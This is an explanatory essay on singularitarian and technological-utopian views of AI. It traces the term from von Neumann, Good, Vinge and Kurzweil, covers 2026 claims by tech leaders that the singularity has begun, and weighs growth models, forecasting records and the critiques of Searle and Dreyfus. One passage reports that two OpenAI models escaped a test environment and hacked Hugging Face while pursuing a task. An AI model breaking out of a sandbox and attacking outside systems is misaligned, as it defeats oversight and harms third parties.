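# Singularitarian and technological-utopian views on AI and their critics

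## What the singularity and technological utopianism mean, and who believes in them

The technological singularity is a hypothesised point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives change too fast for people to predict or follow. A singularitarian expects a singularity and thinks people should act to bring it about or make it go well. Technological utopianism is the older and broader belief that technical progress will bring a near-ideal society, largely by removing scarcity, disease and toil. A person can hold either view without the other. Vernor Vinge, who did most to popularise the word "singularity", thought the event might threaten humanity's survival. Nineteenth-century socialists expected machinery to abolish want, but did not suppose that machines would think.

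Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks for which people use intelligence, such as writing, planning or recognising a face. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can, though definitions differ on which work counts and how skilled the people are. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at almost all intellectual tasks. The gap between AGI and superintelligence is large, but loose talk about the singularity often ignores it. Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. If each step comes faster than the last, the result is an intelligence explosion. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to exceed present human limits, including lifespan.

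### Three senses of "singularity"

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, as 1/x does at zero. Physicists use the word for the centre of a black hole, where their equations give infinite answers. The word fits some of its newer uses badly. Exponential growth has no singularity, because a quantity that doubles every two years becomes enormous but is still finite on any date. A singularity requires the quantity to grow at a rate proportional to something like its own square. It then follows a curve of the form 1/(T − t), which goes to infinity at time T. Nothing in the real economy or in real computers goes to infinity, so a model that predicts this curve must fail by time T.

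People who talk about a technological singularity seldom use the term precisely. In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and one of the founders of AI safety, sorted them into three camps in a short essay, *Three Major Singularity Schools*.

The accelerating-change school holds that technological change feeds on itself and so accelerates, while people intuitively expect it to continue at today's pace. The strong form of this view is that progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so forecasters can predict when future inventions will arrive. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, is the school's best-known member, and his law of accelerating returns is the usual statement of the idea.

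The event-horizon school, which Yudkowsky associates with Vinge, is concerned less with the speed of change than with who or what is causing it. Human minds have produced all technology so far. Once smarter minds take over the work, people can no longer foresee what comes next, because they would need to be about as intelligent as those minds to know what they would do. In the strong form of this view, the future after that point is completely unpredictable.

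The intelligence-explosion school builds on an argument by the British mathematician I. J. Good. Intelligence produces technology. If technology can in turn produce greater intelligence, each gain could lead to another, and ability could rise very far in a short time.

Yudkowsky complained that people mixed these together as if each supported the others, when their strong forms conflict. If Kurzweil can use smooth curves to date the singularity to 2045 and describe life afterwards, no horizon blocks prediction. If self-improving machines cause a sudden jump, the smooth curve breaks just where the forecaster most needs it. Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford, later surveyed the formal models in *An Overview of Models of Technological Singularity* and counted nine uses of the word, with the same three as the main groups. One of the others defines the singularity as the point where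 growth stops speeding up and begins to slow, which is nearly the opposite of what most people mean.

### Where the words came from

The earliest known use of "singularity" in connection with technological change goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann. In 1958, after von Neumann's death, his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about the quickening pace of technology, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before. The remark includes the ideas of acceleration and something like a horizon, but not intelligent machines.

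In 1965, I. J. Good described the kind of machine that could lead to a singularity, though he didn't use that word. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far outdo any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, he reasoned that it would design better ones. He thought it more likely than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

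Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, linked the word "singularity" to intelligent machines, first in a 1983 piece for the magazine *Omni* and then in a 1993 essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He listed four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arise: a computer that "wakes up", a large network that wakes up together with its users, an interface so close that its user counts as superhuman, or biological improvement of the human brain. Only the first is AI in the ordinary sense. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, and he expected it to end the human era. In his view, even drastic technological change would not be a singularity without superintelligence.

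"Singularitarian" is slightly older than that essay. Mark Plus (real name Mark Potts) coined it in 1991 among the Extropians, a circle of transhumanists who hoped for indefinite lifespans and limitless growth. He meant only a person who believes in the concept, but the word later came to mean an activist, or "friend of the Singularity". In 2000 Yudkowsky set out the activist version's beliefs in *The Singularitarian Principles*, which treated the singularity as a natural event, possible and beneficial, that its adherents work towards. In the same year he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. At first he wanted to hasten the singularity. Within eight months he had begun to worry that a very intelligent machine would not automatically be kind, and he turned to the problem of making it so. The activist sense has since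 covered both people who want to hasten the singularity and people who fear it.

Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) brought these ideas to a mass readership. He predicted human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045, and he kept both dates when he returned to the subject in 2024. He also broadened the term "singularitarian" again to mean anyone who understands the singularity and has thought about what it means for their own life. Unlike Good, he combined the singularity with transhumanism, predicting that people would merge with their machines and leave the limits of biology behind.

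Technological utopianism is much older. Condorcet, in the French Enlightenment, expected scientific and social progress to advance together, and in the early nineteenth century socialists such as Robert Owen and Henri de Saint-Simon inspired followers with visions of humanity advancing through science and reason. Edward Bellamy's novel *Looking Backward* (1888), set in a highly mechanised socialist future, inspired hundreds of political clubs in the United States. The Bolsheviks imagined great factories and mechanised farms that would produce everything a society needs. In the 1990s technological utopianism took hold in Silicon Valley with different politics, and its supporters expected digital networks to free the individual from big government. During the dot-com boom some people spoke of permanent prosperity, until the crash. The philosopher Bernard Gendron set out the common reasoning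 in 1977: a technological revolution is under way, growth will continue, growth will end scarcity, and the end of scarcity will end every major social evil. The utopian conclusion depends mostly on the last step, which is a claim about politics and human nature, subjects on which engineers have no special authority.

### The declarations of 2026

In 2026, several of the most powerful people in technology said that the singularity had begun or nearly begun. Kahn (2026) collected their statements in *Welcome to the singularity* and found that Vinge and Kurzweil had meant more by the word than some of the people now using it.

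Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, was early to declare the singularity. In a podcast that LaPresse (2026) reported on 7 January, he said "we have entered the technological singularity" and compared it to an event horizon, the boundary around a black hole past which nothing returns. Vinge's school uses this vocabulary to describe a future that cannot be predicted, but Musk meant that the change is irreversible, and he went on making predictions. At the Davos summit later that month, according to The Star's *Elon Musk says 'singularity' is here* (2026), he thought AI smarter than any human might arrive by the end of the year, and by 2027 at the latest. On his own timetable, then, the cause of Vinge's singularity did not yet exist when he declared it. By the end of January, reacting to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, he was speaking of "the very early stages", as Fortune (2026)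 reported. In the summer he again said the singularity had arrived, on the ground that AI was "already superhuman at many things", although machines have long outperformed people at particular tasks such as arithmetic.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, followed in July. "We're now, like, in the singularity," he said on the podcast *Relentless*, adding that he expected it to be "incredible, hugely positive, awesome for the world". ABC News, in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), took him to mean that AI can now improve itself, which would be the explosion sense. Altman's 2025 essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, describes a milder, gradual transformation in which one new ability after another becomes routine. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, contrasted this with Kurzweil's unmistakable break and pointed out that if the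 transformation begins while people remain in control and daily life looks normal, anyone can read each new capability as another sign that it has arrived. It's hard to say what would count as evidence against such a singularity.

Some people did think they had evidence for it. Days before the podcast came out, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brian Jackson, of the advisory firm Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that this did not prove it, since the models were trying to complete a task that people had set and OpenAI could still shut them down. He wanted to see AI choose its own goals and sustain itself. Those are reasonable things to watch for, but they are signs of autonomy, and none of Yudkowsky's three schools defines the singularity that way.

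Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that AI was helping to build more powerful AI, but that as of early August no company had achieved full recursive self-improvement. People still chose the research goals, checked the results and ran the computing infrastructure. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, prefers to call what is happening "the AI exponential", a phrase that describes accelerating change and doesn't imply a point beyond which the future can't be predicted.

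The least exotic declaration came from the payments company Stripe (2026), whose founders, Patrick and John Collison, and their colleague Will Gaybrick told investors on 19 August that they had "decided that January 1st marked the beginning of the singularity". They conceded that the term was fuzzy, kept their distance from "millenarian forecasts", and said they had seen a large inflection in long-run trends, such as the rate at which people start companies. Kahn reports that incorporations through Atlas, Stripe's service for setting up firms, more than doubled, and that new sign-ups to Stripe rose 50% in a year. Those figures are striking and may well be an effect of AI, but none of them requires a machine that is smarter than a person or that improves itself. In FT Alphaville's *the silicon god delusion*, the writer wonders whether investors are supposed to picture the new companies themselves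 as superintelligent beings. The Collisons come near the horizon sense once, when they write that "nobody can know with specificity how AI will reshape our world", but an investor could have written the same about electricity in 1890.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the fullest case that the singularity has begun. He gave it as a lecture on 17 October at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in Bangkok and published the text in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026). He defines the singularity as AI speeding up science and technology until people find it hard to keep up, and he believes that 2026 brought convincing evidence of its start. He pointed to AI systems supplying core insights on long-open mathematical problems, viruses that researchers had used AI to design from scratch, and laboratory equipment that AI can operate remotely. He also said that Anthropic's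 researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years.

Clark quoted Vinge's line about "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", but his own claim about the present is weaker. He claims that there is acceleration, and supports this with examples. In 财联社's *Anthropic联合创始人：AI有望令美国GDP提升近50% 但恐超出人类掌控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the lecture, he cites an internal Anthropic projection that American output could reach 44 trillion dollars by 2030, against a little over 30 trillion now, if the technology keeps improving. Someone who can still make such a forecast has not reached the point Vinge described. Clark also said that AI remains under human control. He placed the explosion in the future too. *Notes from Jack Clark's Lecture at Oxford* (softanimalsiyer, 2026), an audience member's account of a lecture he gave in May, reports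 that he expects recursive self-improvement by 2028.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind often appears in lists of these declarations, but he put the singularity in the future. "We're at the foothills of the singularity," he said at a Google event in May, and he told Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'*, that he had chosen the line deliberately. At Stanford the same week, in a conversation published by McDowell (2026), he explained that people looking back in ten years would realise they had been in the foothills. He uses "singularity" for the era around the arrival of AGI, which he expects in about 2030, give or take a year. His threshold is human-level machines, which is lower than Vinge's, but he still expects them to have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution, at ten times the speed.

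None of the five claimed that a general greater-than-human intelligence was already at work, or that people had begun to merge with machines as Kurzweil foresaw. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, rejects their declarations in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* and adds that nobody even knows what the word means. He is right that the word is vague, and the declarers' own timetables support him on the horizon and explosion senses. The accelerating-change sense is harder to dismiss. Kahn reports that in October alone OpenAI released 722 AI-generated papers on more than 370 outstanding mathematical problems, some of them famous. It would take measurement to tell whether that is the start of a general speed-up or a burst in one unusually suitable field.

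### The chain of claims

"Has the singularity begun?" is a poor question while the word has this many meanings. The combined outlook of singularitarians and technological utopians does break up into separate claims, though, and people can argue about each of those:

1. Technological progress accelerates, and will go on accelerating.
2. Machines will match human intelligence and then surpass it.
3. Those machines will improve themselves, each generation producing a better one sooner.
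4. As a result the economy will be transformed, with growth far beyond anything on record.
5. Human life will become far better, with an end to most disease and poverty.
6. People therefore have a duty to act now, to hasten all this or to steer it.

Anyone who gives each claim an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all of them together about a 26% chance. This calculation is a little unfair to believers, because some of the claims can hold even if others fail. Good's argument needed only one sufficiently capable machine, not a general law of acceleration. The Collisons expect a much larger economy and build their company around that expectation, but they base their case on new firms and new products and don't appeal to machines that redesign themselves.

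Most of the factions also differ in which claims they accept. Effective accelerationists want AI developed as fast as possible and oppose most restraint, a position that depends on the fifth claim coming true more or less by default. Yudkowsky came to accept the second and third claims but deny that a good outcome follows from them, and he came to see the duty to act as a duty to prevent a catastrophe. Hassabis expects the transformation and calls himself a cautious optimist about the rest, because he thinks the future "is still to be written". People can also doubt the third claim, or have no firm opinion on it, and still regard AI as seriously dangerous, because a machine could help someone make a weapon without improving itself.

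## The argument from exponential progress and its forecasting record

The argument's first claim is that technological progress is accelerating and will continue to do so. Ray Kurzweil gave this claim its best-known form, the law of accelerating returns, and used it to make dated predictions that others can check. If the law holds, machines as capable as people will arrive roughly when he predicted, and he can forecast this without knowing who will build them or how.

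### From feedback to dates

Kurzweil (2001), in *the Law of Accelerating Returns*, begins with positive feedback. People use the tools of one period to make the tools of the next, as when engineers design new chips on computers that run on the old ones. Better tools shorten the work, and success attracts money, which shortens it again. Kurzweil treats biological evolution as an earlier stretch of the same process: the first cells took billions of years, the main animal body plans tens of millions, *Homo sapiens* hundreds of thousands. He reckons that the overall rate of progress now doubles every decade, and that the twenty-first century will therefore bring about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. (Steady doubling gives about 15,000. He thinks the doubling time is shrinking as well.)

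No single technology improves exponentially for long. It improves slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off near some limit, tracing an S-shaped curve. Kurzweil argues that when one technology slows, a new one takes over. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) quotes his description of the result as "a cascade of S-curves", each steeper than the one before, which together form a continuing exponential. He counts five kinds of computing machinery in the twentieth century: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. The four transitions between them are his evidence for this pattern in computing. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, describes only integrated circuits. In 2001 he expected it to end by 2019 but the larger trend to continue. His argument depends mostly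 on the claim that new technologies will keep taking over, because this lets him extrapolate past any limit engineers identify.

To measure the trend, he plotted 49 machines by the number of calculations per second that a thousand dollars would buy. The figure doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He estimated that the brain has 100 billion neurons, each with 1,000 connections that perform 200 calculations per second, for a total of 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. On his curve, a thousand dollars would buy that much computing power in about 2023 and the equivalent of all human brains in about 2049. The brain estimate is rough, but if computing power doubles every year, an error of a factor of ten moves the date by little more than three years.

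Kurzweil concedes that hardware is necessary but not sufficient. For the software, he proposed copying the brain's design by scanning brains in finer and finer detail, eventually with robots the size of blood cells. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes the two resulting predictions, that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do" and that by 2045 people will multiply their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. The second date is his singularity, in the accelerating-change sense. He chose it by picking a level that seemed to him large enough and reading the year off the curve, which does nothing unusual at that point.

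### Exponential, hyperbolic and logistic growth

Write x for the size of something, such as the computing power a dollar buys, x₀ for its size at the start, and t for time. Three simple rules of growth come up in this argument:

- In exponential growth, dx/dt = rx, so x = x₀eʳᵗ. Each doubling takes the same time.
- In hyperbolic growth, dx/dt = kx², so x = x₀/(1 − kx₀t). Each doubling takes half as long as the one before.
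- In logistic growth, dx/dt = rx(1 − x/K), where K is a ceiling. While x is small the last factor is nearly 1 and the growth is nearly exponential. As x approaches K the growth dies away.

Of these, only the hyperbolic curve reaches infinity at a finite date. If the first doubling takes ten years, the next takes five, the next two and a half, and infinitely many doublings fit into twenty years. (Any power of x above 1, not just 2, has the same effect, though the date differs.) An exponential stays finite at every date, and a logistic never exceeds K.

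Kurzweil assumes that computing power is proportional to accumulated knowledge of how to build computers, and that this knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power. Together these assumptions give exponential growth at a constant rate r. He then lets spending on computers grow exponentially too, so r rises over time and the solution is a double exponential, an exponential whose exponent also grows exponentially. (The formula he prints simplifies to slower growth, with t² in the exponent, but the equation he started from does have a double-exponential solution.) Even a double exponential is finite on every date. *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, draws this contrast between a mathematical singularity and exponential growth, and Kurzweil doesn't dispute it. He says in the 2001 essay that growth rates stay finite, and in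 *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006) he explains that he meant a black hole's event horizon, which is hard to see past, not the point of infinite density inside it.

Fisher and Severini recall that in 1904 the historian Henry Adams extrapolated a "Law of Acceleration" from the doubling of coal output. He later concluded that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

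Kurzweil wrote that his models would not approach the physical limits of computation this century, but his fitted formula does, even though its values remain finite. Extended to about 2090, it predicts that a thousand dollars will buy 10⁵⁰ calculations per second. That is roughly the most that a one-kilogram computer could do under known physical laws, according to a calculation by the physicist Seth Lloyd that Kurzweil's defenders like to cite.

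So the growth must slow at some point, and the practical question is whether anyone can predict the slowdown. For example, one quantity might start at 1 and grow logistically towards a ceiling of 1,000, while another starts growing at the same rate but continues exponentially.

| Pure exponential | Logistic with a ceiling of 1,000 |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 9.9 |
| 100 | 91 |
| 1,000 | 500 |
| 10,000 | 909 |

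Suppose an exponential and a logistic curve both start at 1 and initially double about every two years, but the logistic has a ceiling of 1,000. After about thirteen years, the exponential reaches 100 and the logistic is 9% behind, a gap too small to detect amid the scatter in Kurzweil's data on 49 machines. Less than seven years later, the logistic is at half the exponential's value. A forecaster with thirteen years of good data would have had no warning of this slowdown. The same data also can't rule out a ceiling of a million, which would let the trend continue for many more years. Kurzweil's charts do show a close fit to past data, but that fit provides very little evidence about the height of the ceiling.

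### Whether the next S-curve arrives

Theodore Modis, a physicist who fits S-curves professionally, thinks he can do better than that. In *There Will Be No Singularity* (2011), he argues that every real exponential is the early part of a logistic. He calculates that Kurzweil's "knee", the stage at which growth begins to look explosive, can come no later than about 13% of the way to the ceiling. At that point in the example above, the logistic has reached 130 and the exponential about 149. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis concludes that only about one more order of magnitude of growth remains after the knee.

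An exponential curve has no knee. The point where it seems to turn upwards depends on the scale of the vertical axis, and on a logarithmic axis the curve is a straight line. Modis has shown that if growth looks explosive and the ceiling is near, then not much growth is left, but he hasn't found the ceiling.

According to Singularity Weblog's *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity*, Modis also merged twelve lists of turning points in the history of the universe, plus one of his own, into a set of "canonical milestones". Kurzweil used a chart of them as evidence of acceleration. Modis fitted a logistic curve to the same milestones and found that the rate of change had peaked around 1990. Twenty years later, he compared the two forecasts in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*. The exponential trend predicted new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but he saw none.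 The logistic trend puts the next one around 2033, which he suggests may be a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering.

Modis's test is a real one, with dates fixed in advance, but it has two weaknesses. First, Modis himself decides what counts as a milestone, so he must judge, for instance, that gene editing is less important than the transistor. Second, the forecast he tests is one of hyperbolic growth. The gaps between his three missing milestones are seven years and then three, and if they kept shrinking in that proportion, infinitely many later milestones would come before 2021. The failure of that forecast doesn't refute someone who expects only finite growth rates.

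Kurzweil's milestone charts are also open to bias, because people remember recent events in more detail than remote ones, so any list of turning points will tend to cluster near the date it was compiled. Kevin Kelly, whom Kurzweil was answering in 2006, objected that such a chart would show the singularity arriving "now" whenever somebody drew it. Kurzweil responded to the charge that he had chosen events selectively by combining fifteen lists made by other people. That addresses his own bias, but not a bias towards recent events that all the compilers share.

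Chips are better evidence than milestones, and the record there is mixed. In a comment on *Singularity review repost* (2012), a blog post about Kurzweil's book, the computer engineer John Mashey pointed out that clock speeds had stopped at about 3 gigahertz around 2002. Doubling every two years would have taken them to nearly 100 gigahertz by 2012. Manufacturers responded by putting many processors side by side, which Mashey noted worked well for graphics and badly for most other software. It also worked for neural networks, the kind of program behind today's AI. Kurzweil could fairly call this another handover from one S-curve to the next, though his theory gave no reason why the program that mattered most should suit the new chips.

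### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves focused their criticism on software instead. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* summarizes their 2011 argument. They argued that human-level AI needs software, which people could get by understanding the brain scientifically, duplicating a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. Science advances irregularly, and they saw no exponential trend on any of these routes. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes them as saying that understanding the brain's structure is "getting harder as we learn more", an effect they called the complexity brake.

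In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen seemed not to have read his 2005 book. His main reply was that the genome, which compresses to about 50 million bytes, limits how complicated the brain's design can be, and that the brain's apparent intricacy comes from repeating and adjusting the same patterns. But a short description can take a very long time to understand, as with protein folding. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, judged that Allen had given too little support to settle the matter, since nobody had comparable measures of progress in brain science or in AI.

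Developments since then have fit neither view well. Developers took the third route, which Allen had thought unlikely to succeed by 2045. They trained very large neural networks on human writing and got systems that write, program and prove theorems, without first understanding the brain or understanding in detail how the networks work. A complexity brake may well slow brain science, but this progress did not depend on brain science or on the scanned brain Kurzweil had proposed. Diminishing returns to AI research could still slow further progress.

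### Cheap computing and the economy

In *Singularity draft review* (2005), posted as John Q on the blog Crooked Timber, the Australian economist John Quiggin asked what would follow if the hardware trend continued. He began by noting that his copy of Kurzweil's book had taken six weeks to arrive from its American publisher, about as long as a book would have taken to reach his great-grandfather by steamship. A reader replied, correctly, that Quiggin could have downloaded the book if not for contracts and copyright, but those restrictions still delayed it.

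Quiggin took seriously the idea that computers improve a thousandfold every twenty years, and described two possible futures. In one, computers do much the same jobs as before, very fast and at almost no cost, and the rest of the economy continues as before. In the other, digital technology takes over one sector after another, as it had with music and photography, and each sector then improves at the computer industry's pace. By his figures, this had already happened in telecommunications, where the rate of technical progress rose from 4 or 5% a year to about 70% around 1990.

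Which future arrives depends on the elasticity of demand for computing, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. If the price halves and the elasticity is 1.5, people use 2.8 times as much computing and spend 41% more on it, so computing takes up a growing share of the economy. If the elasticity is 0.5, they use 1.4 times as much and spend 29% less, so computing's share shrinks however good it gets. The share holds steady only if the elasticity is 1, which is why Quiggin calls the situation a knife-edge. He thought the true figure was a little above 1. He suggested it might stay close to 1 because many problems may be like weather forecasting, where each equal step in accuracy needs several times as much computation, so exponential growth in hardware produces linear progress.

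When Quiggin reposted the review in 2012, the economist J. W. Mason doubted in the comments that official figures could be used to measure the elasticity. Between 2001 and 2011, the dollar value of America's stock of computers rose 3%, while the official index of its quantity rose 133%, because statisticians count a faster computer as a larger quantity of computing. If spending is flat, this method produces an elasticity close to 1 regardless of how buyers behave. Mason inferred that computing was heading towards the first future, in which it is nearly free and economically minor. His data predate the AI boom, in which companies have spent enormous sums on computing.

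Quiggin (2026) republished the review on 19 October as *The Singularity has been postponed*, with a subtitle that puts superhuman AI twenty years off, "like fusion power". Six weeks later he republished it as *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026) and applied it to the companies now building data centres. Because the price of AI output is falling fast, these companies need demand to grow even faster. He thinks that if superintelligent agents arrive, AI will grow fast enough to take over the economy. If AI transforms coding and mathematics but leaves most other work unchanged, he expects society to gain a good deal and investors to lose most of their money. He finds the second outcome slightly more plausible at present. His argument concerns how much economic change follows from cheap computing alone, not whether machines can become very intelligent.

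### Where the trends stand

The dates of some of Kurzweil's hardware forecasts have now passed. He expected a supercomputer to match his figure for the brain by 2010, and the fastest machines did so around 2012, which makes it a good forecast. His forecast of the price was much less accurate. In 2023 a thousand dollars bought a graphics card capable of about 5 × 10¹³ ordinary calculations per second, or several times 10¹⁴ at the low precision that neural networks tolerate. That was between fifty and four hundred times short of his figure of 2 × 10¹⁶. At one doubling a year, he would be six to nine years late. But Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in computing, estimated in 2022 that the performance of graphics chips per dollar doubled only about every two and a half years, and at that rate even a factor of fifty takes fourteen years. On this measure the doubling time has lengthened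 since 2001, although under Kurzweil's law it should have shrunk.

Total capacity has grown much faster, because people are buying far more chips. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024, or grown 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. This growth is still very rapid, but the part that comes from rising spending can't outpace the economy for ever.

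Kurzweil's argument for exponential progress is strongest for software. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, from September 2026, estimates that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about thirteenfold a year, or halves about every three months. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Under eighteen months later it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold drop and much faster than the average. Nothing on Kurzweil's chart of 49 machines improves that fast. These figures make AI progress look somewhat better than it is, because developers can train small models on questions like those in the test, and because the figures track the cost of existing abilities, not how fast the best systems are gaining new ones.

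### Forecasts of what AI can do

In 2010, Kurzweil graded 147 of his own predictions for 2009, taken from his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He marked 115 entirely correct and 12 essentially correct, and claimed 86% accuracy. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, recruited volunteers through the forum LessWrong, who judged only about half of the book's predictions for 2009 to be true or mostly true. A later group of volunteers judged more than half of its predictions for 2019 to be outright false. Much of the disagreement is over whether a prediction that most people would be using a device counts as correct if the device merely exists somewhere.

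None of this settles whether Kurzweil's 2029 date for human-level AI is right. The date looked eccentric when he proposed it, but it is now close to what the head of Google DeepMind expects. If it proves right, his reasons will still have been partly wrong, since neither a cheap computer with the brain's capacity nor a copy of the brain arrived in time to help.

Cautious forecasters have a poor record on the same subject. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate prediction, gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. An AI did so in July 2025. Williams (2026), who is sceptical of imminent superintelligence, cites this in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* as a sign that the record on capabilities seems to favour the believers. A single miss at 2.3% proves little, because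 well-calibrated forecasters should miss about one such question in forty. However, the superforecasters also set their odds too low on several other AI tests. The tournament's AI specialists did only slightly better on the gold medal, giving it an 8.6% chance.

Williams contrasts this with a scenario for the years up to 2026 that Daniel Kokotajlo, later a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in 2021, and says it has held up surprisingly well. Kokotajlo expected companies to spend heavily on ever larger models and chatbots to become widely used, at a time when few people outside the field had tried one. But scenarios that come true are more likely to be remembered. I. J. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built before 2000, and few people count that forecast when judging the believers' record.

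Kokotajlo's later scenario, *AI 2027*, published with four co-authors in April 2025, is harder to assess. It predicted clumsy, unreliable agents in mid-2025, which fairly describes those on sale at the time. It also predicted that by early 2026 AI would be making algorithmic research 50% faster. The nearest real measurement comes from the evaluation group METR, which according to Williams found that Anthropic's models had been improving on benchmarks at nearly twice their previous rate since October 2025, probably mostly because of AI. Benchmark gains don't directly measure research speed, but the scenario doesn't look late on this point. Nobody can yet assess the forecasts that made it famous, a superhuman programmer in March 2027 and superintelligence by the end of that year. By late 2025, Kokotajlo had moved his own best guess to around 2030.

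Sceptics have made forecasts too. In March 2022 Gary Marcus's essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* argued that enlarging neural networks would not make them reliable and that developers should combine them with the explicit rules and symbols of older AI. ChatGPT appeared eight months later, and by November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The title was wrong as a prediction that progress would stall, but the essay's advice has held up better. The proof came in a form that a conventional program could check line by line, and combining a neural network with such a checker is close to what Marcus recommended.

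### Forecasts of what AI will do to society

Predictions about social effects have been less accurate, even those by people who were right about the technology. In his 2021 scenario, Kokotajlo expected better chatbots, and he also expected AI-driven propaganda and censorship to split the internet into separate ideological territories, each with its own AI-filtered version of events. There is plenty of AI propaganda, but people of different politics still argue on the same platforms. A laboratory can decide to build a larger model and test it within months. Social effects also depend on diffusion, the spread of the technology into real use, which is harder to predict because it involves millions of people.

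Medicine shows the same lag. In *The Singularity Cult*, the science journalist Horgan (2025) recalls debating Kurzweil at a Singularity Summit in 2008. Kurzweil showed slides of accelerating computers, and Horgan listed fields that were making no progress, including cancer and schizophrenia. Horgan now says that ChatGPT surprised him, but that there have been no breakthroughs against cancer or mental illness in the seventeen years since the debate. This is too harsh on cancer research, as immunotherapy has given some patients with advanced melanoma years that they would not have had in 2008. But those drugs came from decades of work on the immune system and owed little to the exponential growth in computing that Kurzweil described. Medicine has also fallen much further behind Kurzweil's forecasts than computing has. He expected robots small enough to travel through the capillaries of the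 brain to be practical by 2030, and no one is close to building them.

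## Whether machines can match and surpass human intelligence

The second singularitarian claim is that machines will match and then surpass human intelligence. Faster chips would support this claim only if computers can be intelligent at all, and some critics reject it regardless of computing power. The philosophers John Searle and Hubert Dreyfus argued, on different grounds, that computers cannot think as people do. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, argues that machines accomplish tasks without any intelligence. The psychologist Steven Pinker and the AI researcher François Chollet doubt that intelligence is a quantity that a machine could have vastly more of.

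### Understanding and skill

In 1980 Searle imagined himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese characters, which he could not read, and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. By following the rules for matching shapes, he passes back answers as good as a native speaker's, yet he understands none of the Chinese. Searle argued that a computer is in the same position, because it manipulates symbols by their form, which is not enough for it to know what they mean. His target was "strong AI", the view that computers with the right programs "can be literally said to *understand*" (quoted in Müller 2021, *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*). He accepted that some machines can think, since he regarded the brain as a machine, and he allowed that an artificial one with the same causal powers might think too.

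The usual reply to Searle's Chinese room argument is that the man in the room is only one part of a system, and that the system as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rule book, do everything in his head and still understand nothing. His critics think that the memorised program might then amount to a second mind within the same person, and philosophers have not settled the matter.

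The singularity argument doesn't depend on whether machines understand what they do. Searle assumes in his Chinese room thought experiment that the replies are perfect, and David Chalmers pointed out in his 2010 analysis of the singularity that the argument depends only on how machines perform. A system that produces better theorems and weapon designs than any person will change the world whether or not it understands them. Consciousness matters for other questions, such as whether switching the system off would wrong it. In a 2014 review of *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Searle argued that computers can't set out to destroy us because they have no motives. But a system can act against people without motives in his sense, as a chess program does when it captures an opponent's queen.

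In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus argued that a skilled driver or chess master sees what a situation calls for rather than applying rules. In his view, people can do this because having bodies and needs and growing up in a shared world gives them a sense of what is relevant. Programmers can't fully write that sense down as rules, because each rule needs further rules about when it applies. Dreyfus therefore expected computers to perform well in closed, formal domains and to fail at tasks like translating everyday language.

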